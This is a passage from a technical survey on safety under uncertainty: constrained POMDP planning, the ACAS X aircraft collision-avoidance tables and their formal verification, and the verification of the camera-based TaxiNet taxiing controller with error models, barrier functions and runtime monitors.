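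The average can also be over several policies. Before each run, the full-belief planner in the grid world picked at random between a policy that met the limit and one that broke it. The guarantee for the learned policies also covers the average over all K rounds, so individual policies, including the last, may exceed the limit.

Replanning after each observation can prevent violations of the limit but also reduce the reward. In a simplified version of the rover's choice of tunnels, Ho and colleagues found that a standard planner earned 12.00 on average and broke the limit in 51% of runs. When it replanned at every step, it never broke the limit, but its average reward fell to 6.12. The planner passed up a safe reward of 10 at the start because its original plan was to gamble later. When it replanned, it rejected the gamble, but the safe reward was no longer available.

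### Imposing the limit at every later belief

Ho and colleagues avoid this by giving each history its own budget, which starts at the limit. After each action, the planner subtracts that action's expected cost under the current belief and divides the result by γ to account for discounting. The expected future cost must then fit within the remaining budget at every belief the policy can reach. Under a 1% limit without discounting, an agent that has taken a 0.6% risk has 0.4% left and can never take the 50% gamble. Under this rule, the planner in the simplified tunnel example takes the safe reward of 10 immediately.

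The amount of reward lost by staying within the budget varies a great deal between tasks. In a larger tunnel problem, the share of runs that exceeded the budget fell from 50% to zero, and the average reward fell from 1.61 to 1.03. On a five-by-five map with seven rocks to investigate, violations fell from 41% to zero, and the reward fell by only 2%. On a seven-by-seven map with eight rocks, the reward was 39% lower.

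Some of these losses may come from the search rather than the stricter limit. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, their program still reached only 15.3 on the five-by-five map after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for an ordinary planner. Ho and colleagues' program also needs a complete model, does its work in advance and may never finish.

A planner that simulates possible futures before each move can handle larger problems. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, give such a planner a separate penalty weight on cost for each simulated history. They tested it on a version of the tiger puzzle with a limit of 0.9 on average cost. With one weight for all histories, the weight settled at a low value and the agent often opened a door immediately. Its average cost was 0.66, within the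 limit, but 59% of individual runs went over 0.9. With separate weights, the agent listened first and 27% of runs went over 0.9, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17.

In a navigation task, separate penalty weights cut violations from 10% to 2% of runs with little change in reward. They didn't help in a carbon-storage task where the limit was zero. Nine runs in ten broke the limit with them, compared with eight in ten without them. Each weight also needs time to settle, and the chosen action isn't guaranteed to be safe if the search stops early.

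Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, address early stopping by deleting unsafe actions from the search instead of penalizing them. They also remove those actions' contribution from the value estimates, which would otherwise reflect choices the agent will never make. At any moment, the remaining actions are safe with respect to the futures examined so far, though the search can still miss a danger in a future it has not examined.

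Their method builds on a constraint that Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) introduced in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*. The constraint has two margins. One sets how probable safety must be at each belief, and the other sets what share of future observation sequences may fall short of that. If safety must be at least 99% probable at each belief but 2% of futures may fall short, the second margin again allows the policy that gambles in 2% of histories.

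Averaging within a single belief can also hide danger. If a step has a 2% chance of a cost of 1 and otherwise a cost of 0, its expected cost is only 0.02, but the average over the worst 5% of cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 0.4. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step.

All these remedies need a model to compute or simulate beliefs, and the windowed learner was meant to work without one. Imposing the limit at every window would not give the same protection, because histories with very different risks can end in the same window. At the two passages, three readings for the left mean a risk of 0.55% if they are the first readings, but 15% if they follow two readings for the right.

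## Aircraft collision avoidance: precomputed advice for an uncertain encounter

Aviation engineers have the kind of model that the windowed learner lacked, because years of radar recordings show how aircraft move. An airborne collision avoidance system uses such a model in the last minute before a possible collision, after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Most large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which applies hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its advice in a table of penalties computed in advance.

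### What the sensors measure

The system sends a radio signal to the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the intruder's transponder replies with its identity and altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the reported altitude is rounded, and the receiver estimates the intruder's direction from small differences in signal strength and phase. Errors in direction persist from one reading to the next, so averaging over a few seconds does little to remove them. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite position through a system called ADS-B, but a transponder reply has to confirm that position before the logic may use it. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder at all.

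No sensor measures what the intruder's pilot intends to do. An aircraft climbing towards another may be about to level off 1,000 feet below it, as its controller instructed, or it may keep climbing. This ambiguity causes many false alarms. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that almost 70% of TCAS advisories in more than four years of US monitoring came from three ordinary procedures: passing 500 feet apart in level flight, levelling off 1,000 feet apart, and flying to or from parallel runways.

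The system also can't predict with certainty what its own pilot will do. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS instructed a Tupolev's crew to climb and a Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the version of TCAS then in use could not reverse its advice when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The current version, 7.1, can reverse it if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach.

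### Computing the table

TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Many other rules compensate for noise and unusual behaviour, and changing one can have effects elsewhere that are hard to predict.

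ACAS X replaces these rules with a Markov decision process, the fully observable counterpart of a POMDP. For vertical advice, the state consists of the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory, and the time τ until they lose horizontal separation. Summarizing all the horizontal motion as τ keeps the table small.

The model gives the intruder random accelerations that average zero and gives the pilot a random reaction time. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards from the moment of possible collision:

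1. Divide the variables into a grid of discrete states, and assign the collision cost to the collision states at τ = 0.
2. Go back one time step. For each state and each possible advisory, average the costs of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and add the cost of the advisory itself.
3. Store the result for each advisory, and take the lowest as the cost of the state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier time step.

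Kochenderfer and colleagues needed up to 10 million states. The computation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

The table sometimes recommends waiting when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, because it can be better to see which of them ends up higher than to commit to a direction and reverse it later. TCAS does not delay its advice in this way. Waiting is sensible even when the present state is known exactly, because the future is still uncertain.

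The version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, also gives horizontal advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists its seven state variables as the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until vertical separation is lost. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

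### Averaging over the belief

In flight, the system doesn't know which state it is in. Once a second, it updates a belief, stored as a set of weighted sample states, and looks up the cost of every advisory in each sample, interpolating between grid points. It then averages the costs and picks the advisory with the lowest average:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the table's cost for advisory a in state s, and b(s) is the probability of that state. This method is called QMDP because it takes the action costs (Q) from the fully observable Markov decision process (MDP). It needs very little computation in flight and accounts for uncertainty about the current state. For example, suppose a manoeuvre costs 5 if the estimated direction is right and 100 if it is wrong. The average cost is 43 when the estimate has a 60% chance of being right and about 6 when it has a 99% chance.

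The flaw in QMDP is that the table's costs are calculated as if the state will be visible from the next step onwards. Suppose the intruder is about to climb or descend, with equal probability, and the aircraft must go the other way. Either manoeuvre has a cost of 5 if it is right and 100 if it is wrong, for an average of 52.5. Waiting for a second has a cost of 1. The table gives waiting a total cost of 1 + 5 = 6 in both states, on the basis that the right manoeuvre will follow, so the rule selects waiting. As long as observations reveal nothing, the belief stays 50–50, the costs stay at 52.5 and 6, and the rule keeps selecting waiting.

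How much this matters depends on how much the system learns each second. The rule stops waiting when the average cost of a manoeuvre falls below 6, which requires 98.9% certainty. The table below assumes one independent reading of the intruder's direction per second of waiting and no deadline. Its last column gives the lowest average cost that any waiting rule could achieve.

| Accuracy of each reading | Average wait under QMDP | Average total cost under QMDP | Lowest possible average cost |
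|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 second | 6 | 6 |
| 85% | 4.2 seconds | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 65% | 26 seconds | 32 | 24 |
| 55% | 226 seconds | 231 | 47 |
| 50% | endless | unlimited | 52.5 |

QMDP makes the right choices with the 85% sensor, although the actual penalty is higher than the 6 in its calculation. With the 55% sensor, it accumulates 226 penalty points by waiting, to avoid a gamble that would add 52.5.

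QMDP also never accepts a higher cost to gain information. Suppose the system could take a reading that is certain to be right, at a cost of 2 instead of the 1 for waiting. QMDP calculates a total cost of 2 + 5 = 7 for the reading and 1 + 5 = 6 for waiting, so it waits, because it assumes that the state will be visible in a second either way. The actual total cost of taking the reading is 7, but in the 50% case the system would keep waiting forever.

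### What limits the waiting

The design of ACAS X reduces both problems. The time to a possible collision is part of the state, so the table includes a deadline. Suppose a manoeuvre in the example has to start within 10 seconds to have any effect. In the last of those seconds, waiting costs 1 + 100 = 101 in both states and a manoeuvre costs 52.5, so the rule chooses a manoeuvre. The deadline limits the loss from waiting, but if the wait has revealed nothing, the choice of manoeuvre is still a coin toss, and the total cost is 62.5 instead of the 52.5 for manoeuvring immediately.

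New measurements also arrive every second, whatever the advice, so the advisory logic doesn't have to choose its advice to get them. When an intruder begins to climb, the change usually shows up within a few readings. QMDP is best suited to this kind of problem, in which information comes quickly and gathering it takes little or no extra action. It is much less suited to a robot that has to go out of its way to observe its surroundings.

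When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, a radio message removes part of the uncertainty. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X then heavily penalizes any advisory that conflicts with the message. The first pilot may still not comply, which was the problem at Überlingen, but the table accounts for a range of pilot responses and the system updates its advice every second.

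### Fewer collisions and fewer alarms in simulation

Developers measure safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for a prototype of ACAS X, a 46% reduction. (Their paper calls this a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains.) ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, 56% fewer in encounters with a planned separation of 500 feet, and 78% fewer at 1,000 feet.

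On parallel approaches, however, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. In this common procedure, two aircraft fly close together on purpose. The table's advice depends on a model of what other pilots are likely to do, and that model was right on average but did not include parallel approaches. A later extension, ACAS Xo, handles them as a special case.

These results are for an early prototype. The developers tuned it over six rounds on the same sets of encounters they used to judge it, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Katz and colleagues describe later testing, including 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and a nine-month trial across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking.

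Very rare failures are hard to study by simulation. If the chance of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, a direct estimate needs billions of simulated encounters. One remedy is to simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail, and tests this method on prototypes of ACAS X. Such a search can find failures but can't show that none are left.

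### Proofs that assume exact inputs

A proof can cover every encounter that satisfies its assumptions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe. They modeled encounters as a hybrid system, which combines continuous flight with discrete decisions, and checked the proof with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe regions with the ACAS X table at the time and found entries whose advisory the theorem did not classify as safe. These advisories would not necessarily lead to a collision, because a later advisory may still correct the first. But the comparison gave the developers specific entries to examine, which a simulation with random encounters might never have reached.

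The 2015 model assumes that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre, and proves conditions under which the other aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. Both models assume that the positions and speeds are known exactly.

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of τ. A network can give odd advice between the points on which it was trained, so Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program, Reluplex, to check the networks.

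Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, so it can leave most units undecided and split into cases only where necessary. It either proves a property for a whole range of inputs or returns an input that violates it.

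Reluplex was tested on prototype networks, not the certified system. It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It also found violations. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report that the conflict is over, but Reluplex found an input for which it does neither.

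A proof of how the network responds to its inputs does not show that those inputs are correct. If a measurement error places the intruder on the wrong side, a strong right turn may be the wrong advice even though the network has the proven property.

Averaging over a belief can select an advisory that is not the best one in any of the states the belief includes. This can happen only when the best advisory differs between those states, because an advisory that is best in all of them is also best on average. In the example above, the best action is to descend in one state and climb in the other, yet under the rule the system waits. Even if an engineer proved that the table always gives a manoeuvre when the state is known, the system could still issue no advisory in flight.

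Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore examined the closed loop. They used tools such as Reluplex to find every advisory a network could give in each small region of states, then determined every way the aircraft could move in response. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under tight limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed those limits, they found encounters that might end in a collision, and they showed that changing the costs could restore the safety guarantee.

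Their method can include pilot delay and sensor error by considering every input the sensors could produce in a given state. Like a shield, it ignores how probable each error is. A larger assumed error allows more possible advisories and flight paths, which makes safety harder to prove. The method does not cover errors outside the assumed range, such as those from a faulty altimeter. Setting a range is fairly easy for errors in altitude but much harder for errors in a camera image.

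*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds probabilities for how the aircraft move, which gives an upper bound on the chance of a collision instead of a yes-or-no answer. The networks are again only loosely modelled on ACAS X.

### Approved, but slow to enter service

RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. The International Civil Aviation Organization recognised ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in November 2022. European Union rules (2025) now let turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or carry more than 19 passengers use either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 of TCAS. FlightGlobal called this the first major change to the European rules since 2015.

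Approval has not yet led to widespread use. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL counted at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS. It said it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed when equipment would be available. The standard for ACAS Xu was published in December 2020, but as of April 2025 the system was not approved for European airspace.

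Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress advice to climb or descend at low altitude, so a better table alone would not have prevented the collision of a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, a Federal Aviation Administration manager told investigators that either system would have given only a traffic alert, which warns of nearby aircraft without recommending a manoeuvre. In a simulation, a prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

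US lawmakers have focused on what aircraft can sense. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate negotiators agreed in November 2026 on requirements for ADS-B In, which lets an aircraft receive the positions that others broadcast. They were still negotiating provisions on military aviation.

### Planning under a limit on the probability of failure

The penalties in the ACAS X table discourage collisions but don't limit their probability. To reach a given level of safety, developers have to repeatedly adjust the penalties and run simulations, which took 15 months for ACAS X. *ConstrainedZero* lets the designer set the acceptable probability of failure directly.

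It searches through possible futures before each action, simulating the observations the controller might receive and the resulting beliefs. The estimated value of waiting therefore reflects only the information the sensor is expected to provide, which avoids QMDP's flaw. A neural network, trained beforehand on simulated runs, estimates the value of each belief, the most promising actions and the probability of a later failure. The search then picks the best action whose estimated probability of failure is below a threshold.

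The threshold can change during the search. With a target of 1%, it rises by 0.99 of a fixed step size whenever an estimate exceeds it, and falls by 0.01 of that step size otherwise. The program also keeps it high enough to leave at least one action available, so the controller can't get stuck like the vehicle outside the two passages. But the threshold used to select actions can be looser than 1%, though never stricter, so 1% isn't a firm limit at every belief. The authors acknowledge that the adaptation may cause deviations from the target.

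One of their experiments uses a simplified version of ACAS X. The aircraft can raise its vertical rate by 5 metres per second, lower it by 5 or leave it unchanged. A run fails if the aircraft is within 50 metres of the intruder's altitude when τ reaches zero. The first alert carries a 1-point penalty, as does each reversal. The results are averages over 100 simulated runs with a target failure probability of 1%.

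| Method | Observed failure rate | Average cost of alerts and reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 0.74 |
| Fixed threshold | 3% | 1.00 |
| Search without the neural network | 32% | 0.00 |
| Network's suggested action, without search | 0% | 0.86 |

The full method had the lowest alert cost of the methods that met the target. The search without a network never issued an alert, which explains its 32% failure rate. The network alone also had no failures and only a slightly higher alert cost, so much of the benefit seems to come from training.

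A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 100 runs without a failure 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would do so about 5% of the time. The difference between no failures and three could also be due to chance.

The belief in this experiment is simpler than the one in ACAS X. A Kalman filter represents it by an average and a spread, and the neural network receives only summary figures of this kind. If an intruder will either climb steeply or descend steeply, the average is level flight, even though the intruder will not fly level. The weighted samples in ACAS X can represent the two possibilities separately, although QMDP then assumes that the true one will be known within a second.

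## Taxiing by camera: verifying a controller that sees through a neural network

TaxiNet is a common test case for proving the safety of controllers that rely on a camera, whose errors are much harder to bound than an altimeter's. Boeing developed this experimental neural network to help aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer, and each steering command changes the next camera image.

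### No formula for the view from the aircraft

A camera on an aircraft three metres left of the centreline can produce countless different images, depending on the sun, the rain, the skid marks and where the dashes of the line fall. A proof that covers all of them needs a rule for identifying which combinations of 216,000 colour values are views from that position. Nobody has such a rule, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images that a system might encounter.

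Tools such as Reluplex can check a network for every input in a given range. But if every pixel may take any value, the range consists almost entirely of static, and how the network responds to static doesn't matter. A narrow range around one photograph covers small amounts of noise, but Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that it misses skid marks and changes in lighting.

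Test scores are easier to obtain than proofs, but a good average score doesn't show that the closed loop is safe. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that TaxiNet's average error on 11,108 images was 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. A network that is always 1.2 metres off would have that average position error, but so would one that is exact in 85% of images and 8 metres off in the rest, and 8 metres is the furthest the aircraft may stray from the centreline. The average also comes from a fixed set of images, whereas in operation an error steers the aircraft to a new position and so affects which images the camera takes next.

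### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz and colleagues verified a smaller network for the same task. It reads a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Their method replaces the camera with a second network that draws the runway:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from it, along one 200-metre stretch of runway.
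2. Train a generator to produce similar images. Its inputs are the position, the heading and two extra numbers, which account for variation such as where the dashes fall. During training, another network tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
3. Copy the generator into a simpler network that verification tools can handle, and connect its output to the controller's input. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command.
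4. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command, whatever the two extra numbers are.
5. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could be in one time step later.
6. Mark all cells off the runway as failures, then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

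With p for the sideways position, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, the equations for steps 4 and 5 are:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates, v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the 5-metre distance between the front and back wheels.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. Like a shield, the method ignores probabilities. A marked cell may also be safe, because the ranges in steps 4 and 5 include some movements the real aircraft could never make.

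The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In most of the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also tracked the set of cells the aircraft could reach from any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. After 16 seconds the set had shrunk to a small region near the centre, and it then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there.

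Analysing one step at a time makes the reachable set larger than necessary, because each step discards information about which positions and headings occurred together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this excess by analysing several steps at once. With cells twice as high and wide, the one-step methods could no longer prove safety at 3 seconds, but a two-step analysis could.

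The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would not have covered the dashes. To detect such gaps, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make, and they chose a generator for which these distances were small. The distances were not zero, so even the training images may lie just outside the set that the proof covers. The measure also can't reveal a kind of weather that is missing from the training images, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

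### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling images at all. They treat the camera and TaxiNet as a single component that receives the true state and returns an estimate, which is sometimes wrong:

1. Sort the aircraft's states into five positions (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and three headings (straight, left, right).
2. Run TaxiNet on the 11,108 images, whose true states are known, and count how often it mistakes each state for another.
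3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Combine these with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and use PRISM, a program that analyses random processes, to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees.

The counts for heading give the following probabilities:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
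| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, 70% of the heading estimates are correct. To see what this means for safety, consider an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. In this model it needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and the published probabilities are enough to work out the risk by hand. To leave on the right, it has to make three mistakes in a row:

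- it turns right for no reason, usually because TaxiNet estimates that it is pointing left (26.6%);
- now right of the centre and pointing right, it carries on instead of turning back (19.9%);
- at the far right, it carries on again (17.2%).

The product is 0.9%. On the left, the same three mistakes have probabilities of 12.1%, 2.8% and 1.6%, with a product of only 0.005%. More than 99% of the risk is therefore on the right, where TaxiNet is poor at detecting an outward heading. TaxiNet also identifies the far left position correctly in only 25% of images. An average gives these errors the same weight as the others, but they do little harm because the controller gives the same command for "left" and "far left" and the estimates of a left heading are good.

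The probabilities were estimated from a limited number of images. There are 4,084 images from the centre but only 398 from the far left, so the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the centre and 4 for the far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to turn this uncertainty into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. PRISM could analyse a horizon of 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not get beyond 4 steps in two hours. To reach 4 steps, the researchers had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. In a shorter test, including these mistakes made very little difference.

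A more serious assumption is that each step's error is independent of the last. If a shadow across the taxiway causes one wrong estimate, it will probably cause the next one too. The proof by Katz and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, because it allows for the worst image at every step. But it can't give the probability of a failure, and it needs a generator, which is harder to build for full-size images than a table of errors.

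### A safety margin for a wrong estimate

Control engineers usually start from a bound on the estimation error and design the controller to tolerate it. A common tool is the control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It works like a safety margin. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the controller must choose u so that

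h′(x) (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant. The general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of αh. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter, a component that overrides the main policy when necessary, can enforce the inequality by choosing the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

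This requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with an estimate x̂ that is wrong by at most ε, and subtract a term for the error:

h′(x̂) (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε (L₁ + L₂|u|) ≥ −α h(x̂)

L₁ and L₂ limit how much the rest of the inequality can change per unit of error in the state. L₂ covers the effect of the command, so stronger commands need a larger margin when their effect depends on a state the controller doesn't know exactly. If the inequality holds at the estimate, the original inequality holds at every state within ε of the estimate.

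Suppose an aircraft must stop before a line at distance d, and the controller sets its speed v directly. The margin is h = d, which shrinks at the rate v, so the original inequality becomes v ≤ αd. Under this limit, the aircraft slows smoothly as it approaches the line and never crosses it. With α = 0.5 per second, it may travel at 5 metres per second when 10 metres from the line and at 1 metre per second when 2 metres away.

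Now suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 2 metres. The controller still sees 2 metres to go when the aircraft reaches the line, so the aircraft crosses at 1 metre per second and comes to rest 2 metres beyond it. In the robust version, L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 0, which gives

v ≤ 0.5 (d̂ − ε)

With ε = 2 metres, the same aircraft stops at the line. If the camera underestimates the distance by 2 metres instead, the aircraft stops 4 metres short, because the controller has no information about the direction of the error.

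Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 images used camera input to estimate the Segway's position and tilt. With an ordinary safety filter, the Segway exceeded the limits. With a filter designed for estimation errors of up to 0.2, it stayed within them, even though the largest error in that run was slightly higher, at 0.201.

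The theory also indicates where to collect training images. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images from nearby states, so halving that part takes four times as many images. States where the controller can tolerate little error need the most images. TaxiNet's test set has about ten times as many images from the centre as from the far left, so it is better suited to measuring average performance than to supporting a safety argument.

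Dean and colleagues assume that an image determines the state uniquely, even if the network's estimate of that state is imperfect. When two very different states produce the same image, ε has to be at least half the distance between them. The robust filter is then in the same position as the vehicle outside the two passages and may have no useful command left. It handles imprecise state estimates much better than images that lack the information needed to determine the state.

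### When a good estimator meets a good controller

Control theorists have known since 1978 that testing the estimator and the controller separately isn't enough to avoid these problems, even for linear systems without neural networks. When the state of a linear system is visible, a linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimizes the sum of squared deviations and squared commands. It also tolerates modelling errors well. The system stays stable even if the actuator's strength falls to half its assumed value or rises without limit. The Kalman filter is the best estimator for a linear system when the noise is Gaussian. Feeding its estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal when the state is hidden.

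Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin of stability this combination is guaranteed to have. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample is a system with two state variables, only one of which the sensor measures. Let m be the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

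m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The weight on deviations from the target is q, and the assumed intensity of the disturbances is σ. When both are 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than assumed. That margin falls to 0.7% when both are 100 and to 0.01% when both are 10,000.

If the model is exactly right, the combination is stable and no controller does better on average. But the filter predicts the effect of each command from the assumed strength of the actuator. When the real effect is stronger, the estimate has an error that depends on the command, and the regulator acts on that error. Raising q makes the regulator react more strongly to the estimate, and raising σ makes the filter react more strongly to the sensor. Either change reduces how much error in the assumed actuator strength the system can tolerate.

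Doyle's result shows that a good estimator and a good controller don't necessarily make a safe pair. TaxiNet is not a Kalman filter, though, and the result doesn't establish that any particular taxiing system is unstable. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, and suggested improving them by adding artificial noise to the filter's model.

### New light, new weather, another runway

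Each of these methods depends on images already collected, whether to train a generator, count errors or set ε. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a change by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading estimates were 91% accurate on bright images and 54% on dark ones.

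They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and straight. These are worst cases over all such starts:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
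| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would be right only if the light changed at random from one step to the next, which doesn't happen. It is ten times the true figure for a bright day and a little over half the true figure for a dark one, so a narrow confidence interval around it would contain neither.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when the order of lighting and weather conditions is unknown. If the probability of failure in each stretch is at most ε under every condition, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 2% and ten stretches, the bound is about 18%. For the rule to apply, the possible positions at the end of each stretch must meet the starting conditions for the next. An expert also has to list the lighting and weather conditions in advance and supply images of each.

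Another approach is to use run-time monitors, which check during operation whether the conditions still hold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to landing by camera and divides them into three types. The first type checks the operating conditions (for example, whether it is night), the second compares each image with the training data, and the third looks for anomalies in the network's internal values and outputs.

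Păsăreanu and colleagues had already built a monitor that checks TaxiNet's internal values, using rules learned from a separate set of 5,554 images. It rejected 18% of the 11,108 test images, and heading accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76%. In the calculation above, this lowers the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to 0.4%. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. In the model, the ten attempts are independent, which makes an abort extremely rare, and the aircraft stays still during them. A real aircraft would keep rolling, though, and in fog the second image will probably be as bad as the first.

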